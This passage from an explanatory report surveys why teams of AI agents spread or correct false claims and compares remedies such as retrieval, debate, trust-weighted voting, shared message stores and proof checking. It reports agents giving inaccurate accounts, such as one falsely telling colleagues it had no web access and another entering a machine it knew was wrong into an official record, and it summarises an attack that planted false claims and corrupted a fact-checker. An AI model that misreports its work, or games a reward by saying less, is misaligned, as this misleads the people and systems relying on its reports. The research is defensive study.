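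The 17.2 figure also isn't evidence that false claims spread from agent to agent, because the independent agents exchanged no messages. The trace-level factor did not significantly predict success by itself once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams. Their measurements of factual errors are more relevant. Designs in which agents checked each other's work, or a coordinator checked it, had 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while the independent design had 4.6% more. Communication seems to have removed more false claims than it spread, even though it did not increase the number of tasks completed overall. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might behave differently.

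### False claims among other failures

Researchers who classify team failures find that many do not begin with a false claim. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues developed from records of teams at work, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: failures to follow specifications, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the task. False statements have no group of their own, although one could be part of a failure in any of the three.

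In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 851 records labelled with the MAST categories and found that a team's layout was strongly associated with how it failed. Pipelines were especially prone to withheld or ignored information, while teams with a central coordinator were especially prone to verification problems. The layouts came from different frameworks, which could explain some of the association, but Liu and colleagues report broadly similar patterns in 408 runs that used a single framework.

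A handoff failure can lead to a false claim. In one example, a team is building a tool for transferring files, and a reviewer asks for tests of interrupted transfers. The tester instead adds tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and at the next review the team accepts them as correct. The team now has a false belief about the state of its task because it ignored a message that was available to everyone, not because a fact was missing from the training data.

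*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) identifies 20 kinds of failure among agents that work for different people or organisations and hold private information. The taxonomy is drawn from more than 2,500 runs. By the paper's definitions, only three of the 20 consist mainly of an agent saying something false.

| What goes wrong | Kinds of failure | Example |
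|---|---|---|
| An agent states something false | 3 | It lists a document as "not provided" although a colleague it never contacted has it |
| An agent does not check a claim, or does not act on a contradiction | 4 | It treats a colleague's description of a source as if it were the source |
| Delegation, handoffs, records or conduct go wrong | 13 | It files a report before a colleague has replied |

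The kinds of failure overlap somewhat, since two agents that file contradictory records cannot both be right. The table counts kinds of failure, not how often each happened, and Shekkizhar and colleagues do not estimate overall rates.

Some of the false claims spread. In one test, only one agent could reach the web, but the software had blocked its usual browsing tool. The agent told a colleague that it had no access, although it could have used a command-line tool, as another agent in the same role did successfully. In such cases, the rest of the team could accept the report as true and stop trying.

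Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source, unprompted, to test another agent's factual claim. They may have missed some cases because software did much of the labelling, but the result is notable for models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It is consistent with the corrections in *Hallucination Cascade* because agents there could draw on general knowledge, whereas the facts in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs were often in documents that only one agent held.

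Agents sometimes recognised an error but still repeated it. In a simulated security incident, an analyst had evidence that one machine was compromised and told the lead agent that the lead had isolated a different one. The lead refused to change its decision. The analyst described the conflict in its report but still entered the wrong machine in the official field.

### Where coverage comes in

In the spreading model, false claims spread at the same rate if agents adopt and correct them equally often, whether the claims come from a gap in the training data, an outdated notice, a misread chart or a deliberate lie. Evidence that errors cascade is therefore not evidence that poor coverage caused them. The losses on the Minecraft task and most of the failures in the October taxonomy could occur in a team whose members had no gaps in their knowledge.

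Coverage could still affect the correction rate, because an agent that knows a subject is more likely to notice a colleague's mistake. The contrast between general topics and company figures suggests this, but it is not a controlled comparison. When Singh and Pawar asked five models to find the planted errors at the first stage without documents, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. The models usually spotted altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts, so they may have relied mostly on whether a figure seemed plausible. A model that remembered Boeing's accounts could also have recognised the false figure, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

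The differences between topics in *Hallucination Cascade* give little support to training-data coverage as an explanation. Scores were lowest for photosynthesis (0.265) and highest for black holes (0.487) and the Roman Empire (0.473), yet people have written extensively about all three. A topic's breadth and how much of it the reference list includes may matter more.

A better test would plant errors in both famous and obscure facts, keep the team the same, and measure how often later agents corrected each kind. None of these studies did that. Public training data cannot contain private documents, so more training text would not help the next agent correct errors about them. Giving that agent the document would help.

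The second half of step 4 is therefore true only under certain conditions. A false claim spreads easily when the next agent has no source to check and no knowledge of its own, or when it notices the problem but cannot or does not act. Teams of copies of one model are at particular risk, because an agent is unlikely to recognise an error that comes from a gap in knowledge it shares with the agent that made it.

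## What reduces false claims in agent teams

A remedy for false claims can give an agent information it lacks, make it less likely to answer without that information, or keep a wrong answer from reaching the rest of the team. Task scores are a poor measure of how well these remedies work, because a team can get more answers right while giving more false reasons for them.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) measured both. They had four models answer medical exam questions, answer questions about patients' discharge notes, and find unsupported statements in patient summaries. Each model worked alone and in three kinds of team made of copies of itself. A separate model then split every written explanation into individual claims and checked them against reference material.

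Teams had higher task scores than a single agent in 23 of 36 comparisons. The rate of false or unsupported claims clearly fell in only four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, across the other three models. In the remaining 24, the change could have been due to chance. The agents had no search or other tools and ran without their reasoning modes, so the study tests the effect of discussion among copies of the same model.

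### Retrieval from sources

The most direct way to make up for a gap in training data is to give the agent the missing fact. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to a model's input.

When Jang and colleagues increased their teams from three agents to seven, the rate of false or unsupported claims on exam questions rose slightly in five of six comparisons. They write that "no amount of conferring gives a model a fact it does not have". Replacing one agent with a more capable one had a much larger effect. In a team of Llama 3.2 3B agents, references contradicted 14.8% of the claims in the final explanations, compared with 4.4% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final version from the same drafts. GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the weaker agents' drafts did not help.

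A model can make unsupported claims even when it has the right document. In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on FACTS Grounding, where each question comes with a document that must fully support the answer. Only 57% of the model's answers passed. Real searches make the task harder because they also return irrelevant documents. In one collection they used for training, 88% of the retrieved documents had nothing to do with the question.

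Retrieval also fails if the search misses the right passage or returns an outdated one. If all the agents in a team read the same search results, they will share the mistake, just as copies of a model share the gaps in its training data.

### Written records of the task

An agent can avoid many false claims about the state of a task by keeping notes. In the 2023 bomb game, Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 agents to update a short text after each observation, recording facts such as the contents of a room or the order of a bomb's wires. The text stayed in the agent's input after the original observation had dropped out.

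With this record, the share of invalid actions fell from 28.2% to 13.9%, a reduction of 50.7%. An invalid action was any output that the game's rules did not allow, such as inspecting a bomb in a room without one. Some of these were probably slips in wording rather than false beliefs.

Current models can keep far more history than those agents could, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning was preserved, which suggests that memory still matters.

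A record preserves mistakes as well as facts. If an agent wrongly notes that a bomb is safe, every later step may rely on the note. An entry is more trustworthy if software writes it directly from the result of an action than if an agent writes it from memory.

### Debate

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's reasoning, revise their answers and finally vote. This is meant to let agents catch errors that others missed. Testing whether reading other agents' work helps requires comparing debate with letting each agent revise alone.

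Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made that comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, using teams of ten copies of a small model over three rounds. In debate, each agent saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In isolated revision, each agent saw only its own previous answer, and in a third condition, it saw other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right. The arithmetic test uses word problems with unusually large numbers, and the other test uses difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and logic.

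| Test and model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Isolated revision | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Multiple choice, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
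| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Isolated revision scored higher than debate in all six rows, and debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Debate looks impressive in several rows when compared only with a single attempt. It was significantly worse than the best alternative for Qwen and Ministral, but the differences for Llama could have been due to chance.

Debate can work very badly, as it did for Ministral agents on arithmetic problems. After reading each other's reasoning, agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time and corrected wrong ones only 10.7% of the time. At least one agent found the right answer to 53.0% of the problems, but the team chose it for only 20.7%. The answers were whole numbers, often large ones, so lucky guesses cannot explain much of that gap.

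Qwen's agents improved after reading one another's arithmetic, correcting 18.8% of wrong answers and abandoning only 6.9% of right ones. But the team whose agents revised alone scored slightly higher, so a second look at the problem may have been enough. The second turn also gave agents more room to work, because each turn was limited to 350 tokens.

These models were small and had no tools, sources or assigned roles, and the tests counted wrong answers rather than false claims in the reasoning. The clinical study did count false claims and found that the effect of debate depends on the model. On exam questions, debate raised the rate of false or unsupported claims from 29.7% to 35.1% for Llama 3.2 3B but changed it little for GPT-5.4-mini, from 15.3% to 14.3%.

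Specific feedback worked better than discussion for most of the models. Jang and colleagues showed each model which of its claims the checking model had flagged and asked it to rewrite its explanation. On exam questions, claims contradicted by references fell by 53% for GPT-5.4-mini and 19% for Qwen3-32B, but did not fall measurably for Llama 3.2 3B. The feedback on exam questions also included the reference each flagged claim was checked against, so it supplied information as well as pointing out the error. The same checking model judged the rewritten explanations, which may have made the improvement look larger than it was.

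### Confidence, fact checking and isolation

A team can also limit which claims it accepts, for example by requiring agents to agree. In one of the clinical teams, the final agent could adopt a conclusion only if at least two of three specialists had reached it independently. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this team reduced the share of claims that references contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the share that references could neither support nor refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. Perhaps the final agent took the right conclusions from the specialists and added its own details to explain them.

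Another option is to give more weight to confident agents, which works only if their confidence tracks their accuracy. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, GPT-5.3 had an average confidence of 90.2% and was right 78.1% of the time, while Qwen3.8-Max had an average confidence of 88.7% and was right 86.4% of the time. Weighting by stated confidence would have given slightly more influence to the less accurate model.

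The paper's defence bases trust on an agent's record instead. An agent's weight in the final vote is

1 / (1 + λH)

where H is the share of its claims judged false and λ sets how severe the penalty is. If λ is 10, an agent with no false claims has a weight of 1, and an agent with 20% false claims has a weight of one third. The defence also checks claims against outside evidence and switches off any agent whose rate of false claims exceeds a limit.

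In the test, teams of six agents from three model families exchanged answers for five rounds on 1,317 factual questions. The table shows each part of the defence separately, in runs where an attacker planted false claims or corrupted the checker.

| Defence | False claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 81.2% |
| Isolation of unreliable agents | 10.4% | 82.9% |
| Trust weighting | 9.7% | 83.6% |
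| Fact checking | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| Trust weighting and fact checking | 8.3% | 85.3% |
| All three | 7.2% | 86.7% |

When teams were under attack, the full defence cut the rate of false claims by 39%, from 11.8% in an undefended team to 7.2%. This result is weak evidence about ordinary use. Without an attack, the defence cut the rate from 1.8% to 1.2%, a reduction of a third but only 0.6 of a percentage point.

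Of the defence's three parts, fact checking helped most when used alone, and the other two also rely on verdicts about which claims are false. An attack that biased the checker towards accepting false claims did more damage than corrupting one or two agents, and it left 9.2% of claims false even with the full defence.

Isolation can also reduce accuracy. Lowering the limit on false claims from 20% to 10% reduced the overall false-claim rate from 7.2% to 6.1%, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.1%. The stricter limit switched off nearly two of the six agents on average, which also removed any correct answers they would have contributed.

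### Small steps with a vote at each

An agent that makes one mistake in every 1,000 steps will almost certainly fail at a million-step job if every step has to be right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided this by giving each step to a fresh agent and holding a vote before moving on.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each agent saw only the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the software kept asking new agents until one answer was a set number of votes, k, ahead of every other.

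Suppose each agent is right with probability p, all the wrong answers are the same, and errors are independent. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the whole job succeeds about 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.99, a vote goes wrong about once in a million steps, and the job succeeds only about a third of the time. A larger k can make up for the lower p.

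No value of k helps if agents are usually wrong in the same way. If p is 0.4, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when k is 3 and under 2% when k is 10, so raising k makes a wrong decision more likely. When the wrong answers vary, voting can still work with p below one half, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and a k of 3. They discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, both signs that an agent had become confused. This mattered because the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps, but this happened much more often when the researchers counted long and badly formatted responses as votes.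 One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Its steps are small and share the same form, and the prompt contains a correct strategy. The researchers knew the right move at every step, so they could estimate p in advance and choose a suitable k. A company that wants agents to process insurance claims would first have to work out how to divide the work into steps, then measure how often agents got each kind of step right. If the division is wrong, the team can fail even when it executes every step correctly.

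### Shared message stores

Teams also fail when an agent that other agents depend on crashes or stalls. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced direct messages with a shared store that works somewhat like the web. An agent can publish a finding with references to the messages and documents it used, search the store for relevant findings, or open a particular message. Each search returns a limited number of results, so the amount an agent reads doesn't grow with the size of the team.

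No agent has to wait for another, and an agent's messages remain after it stops working. A team of N agents with one failed member did about as well as a team of N − 1 agents with no failures.

The search ranks messages partly by how often later messages cite them. Each citation moves a message's weight a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1, and the weight decays gradually over time. If the fraction is 0.2, ignoring decay, the first citation raises the weight from 0 to 0.2 and the second to 0.36. Qi and colleagues found that citations were a useful sign of quality, but a plausible false message could gain weight if other agents built on it before anyone checked it.

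In the study's test with the largest gains, agents looked for 20 contradictions that the researchers had planted in software documentation. A single Claude-5-Sonnet agent found 10.6% of them, and a team of eight found 57.5%. The scoring did not penalise reports of contradictions that did not exist. The larger team found more real contradictions, but the study does not show whether it made fewer false claims.

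A crash is also easier to recover from than a hallucination, because a crashed agent stops adding to the store while a hallucinating agent keeps publishing. Another agent could use the references to trace a claim to its source, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents seldom make such checks unless prompted.

A new team design may score better for reasons other than coordination. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) warn that many comparisons change the information available to agents as well as how they coordinate. They tested five team designs on 100 prediction-market questions, keeping the model, tools and prompt template the same. No two designs differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In Qi and colleagues' tests, even a single agent with a private store did better than an ordinary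 agent, so part of the benefit came from keeping notes.

### Checks that do not rely on a model's opinion

Votes and debates depend on the models' own judgments, so they fail when most agents accept the same wrong answer. A proof checker such as Lean instead tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from stated rules, and rejects any step that does not, whether or not the model's training data included anything similar.

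A team with a reliable checker needs only one correct attempt at a problem. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct attempt in n is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 500. A vote among the same attempts would probably fail, since about 99% of them would be wrong and some of those may agree with one another. If the chance of a correct attempt is zero, the checker cannot help the team find the answer, but the team will accept no answer instead of a false one.

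The largest example so far is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running in parallel proved that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The agents used an unreleased model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

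OpenAI had asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, so some groups were bound to be trying to prove something false. People also guided the work. After a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups.

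The agents reached their proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Quanta Magazine reported that this formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. OpenAI did not report how many contained false claims or compare this group with a smaller one, so the project is not evidence that large teams hallucinate less. Many of the messages could have been wrong without affecting the result, because the final proof had to pass a check that did not depend on the agents agreeing. The effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), but most of that paid for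 finding a proof, which costs much more than checking one.

Small models also benefit from a checker. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, which required complete proofs in Lean, the share of problems solved rose from 24% to 56% as the number of Qwen3.5-9B agents increased from one to 16. Agents that worked in parallel without communicating also solved more problems as their number grew, but fewer than agents with the shared store.

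Even a perfect checker can verify only the claim it is given. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Software tests are weaker because they cover only selected cases. A sorting program might pass ten tests and still fail on an empty list. A team can also test the wrong thing, as in the file-transfer project where the tester checked a function for squaring numbers.

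### Claims with no cheap check

Many useful claims cannot be checked with a proof checker or a program test. In the clinical study, the checking model compared claims about exam questions with an expert's explanation and then searched 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and reference articles. For GPT-5.4-mini working alone, these sources contradicted 4.2% of claims and neither clearly supported nor refuted another 11.0%. These unsettled claims made up most of those counted against the model, although some may have been true.

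The share of claims that the available evidence cannot settle is smaller for simple facts. In *Collective Hallucination*, which used general-knowledge questions, it was 2.6% of about 85,000 claims.

Forecasts are hard to check because nobody can test them until the event has happened or failed to happen. Causal explanations, such as the supply-chain story in the report on Boeing's costs, are also hard to check. In science, the only convincing check may be an experiment that takes far more resources than writing the proposal. When the evidence for a claim is in another organisation's private files, an agent may have no way to see it.

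In these cases a team can still check the parts of a claim that have a source, mark the rest as uncertain, and leave important decisions to a person with relevant knowledge. It can also abstain, although the usual scoring rules discourage that.

### Training agents together

Most remedies so far leave the models unchanged, but *MARCH* trains a model to make fewer unsupported claims by having it play three roles. A solver answers a question from retrieved documents. A proposer turns the claims in that answer, especially numbers, into separate questions. A checker then answers those questions from the documents without seeing the solver's answer. The reward is 0 if all the checker's answers match the solver's claims and −1 if any differ, so people don't have to supply correct answers for training.

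Hiding the solver's answer from the checker is meant to prevent the checker from approving a claim just because it sounds plausible. Suppose the solver writes that a trial had 480 patients when the number in the document is 840. A checker that sees "480" might overlook the swapped digits, but one that is asked "How many patients were in the trial?" has to look up the number.

This training improved Llama 3.1 8B's use of documents. In one set of experiments, its FACTS Grounding score rose from 57.1% to between 76.6% and 81.5%, depending on the training questions and which roles were trained. A separate, larger model judged whether the documents supported each answer.

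When both the solver and the checker were trained, the model's average accuracy on questions that require combining facts from several documents rose from 19% to between 36% and 38%. This suggests that the model did not just learn to say less, which it could have done because an answer with nothing to check would also receive the full reward. The gains may be somewhat inflated because Li, Zhang and colleagues chose which version of the model to report by its performance on the same tests.

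The benefit of training the roles together is less clear. The researchers also tried a version that trained only on the solver's answers, while the checker's answers still determined the reward. With biomedical training questions, this version scored 77.1% on FACTS Grounding, compared with 81.5% when both roles were trained. With general questions, it scored 80.1%, compared with 76.6% when both were trained. Most of the improvement on this test seems to come from rewarding answers that pass a blind check.

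*MARCH* uses the same model for all three roles, so it does not test training with varied partners. The solver and checker earn the full reward if they misread a document in the same way or if they both accurately repeat a document that is wrong.

Evidence on training with varied partners comes mainly from games. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population of different partners. In the results Chirra and colleagues compare, it scored 46 with unfamiliar partners in OvercookedV2's simpler Grounded Coordination layout, while ordinary self-play scored −55. But it scored 64 with its own partners, against 154 for self-play, and in the simpler Demo Cook layout it did worse than self-play with both kinds of partner. Chirra and colleagues point out that training with a population takes a lot of computation, and that nobody knows how to build one that represents the partners an agent will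 meet.

These were small networks that made no statements, so their scores cannot show whether training with varied partners reduces false claims. A language model trained with unreliable partners might learn to check what they tell it. It might also learn to ignore them and do the work alone, which could raise its task score without making its own claims more accurate.
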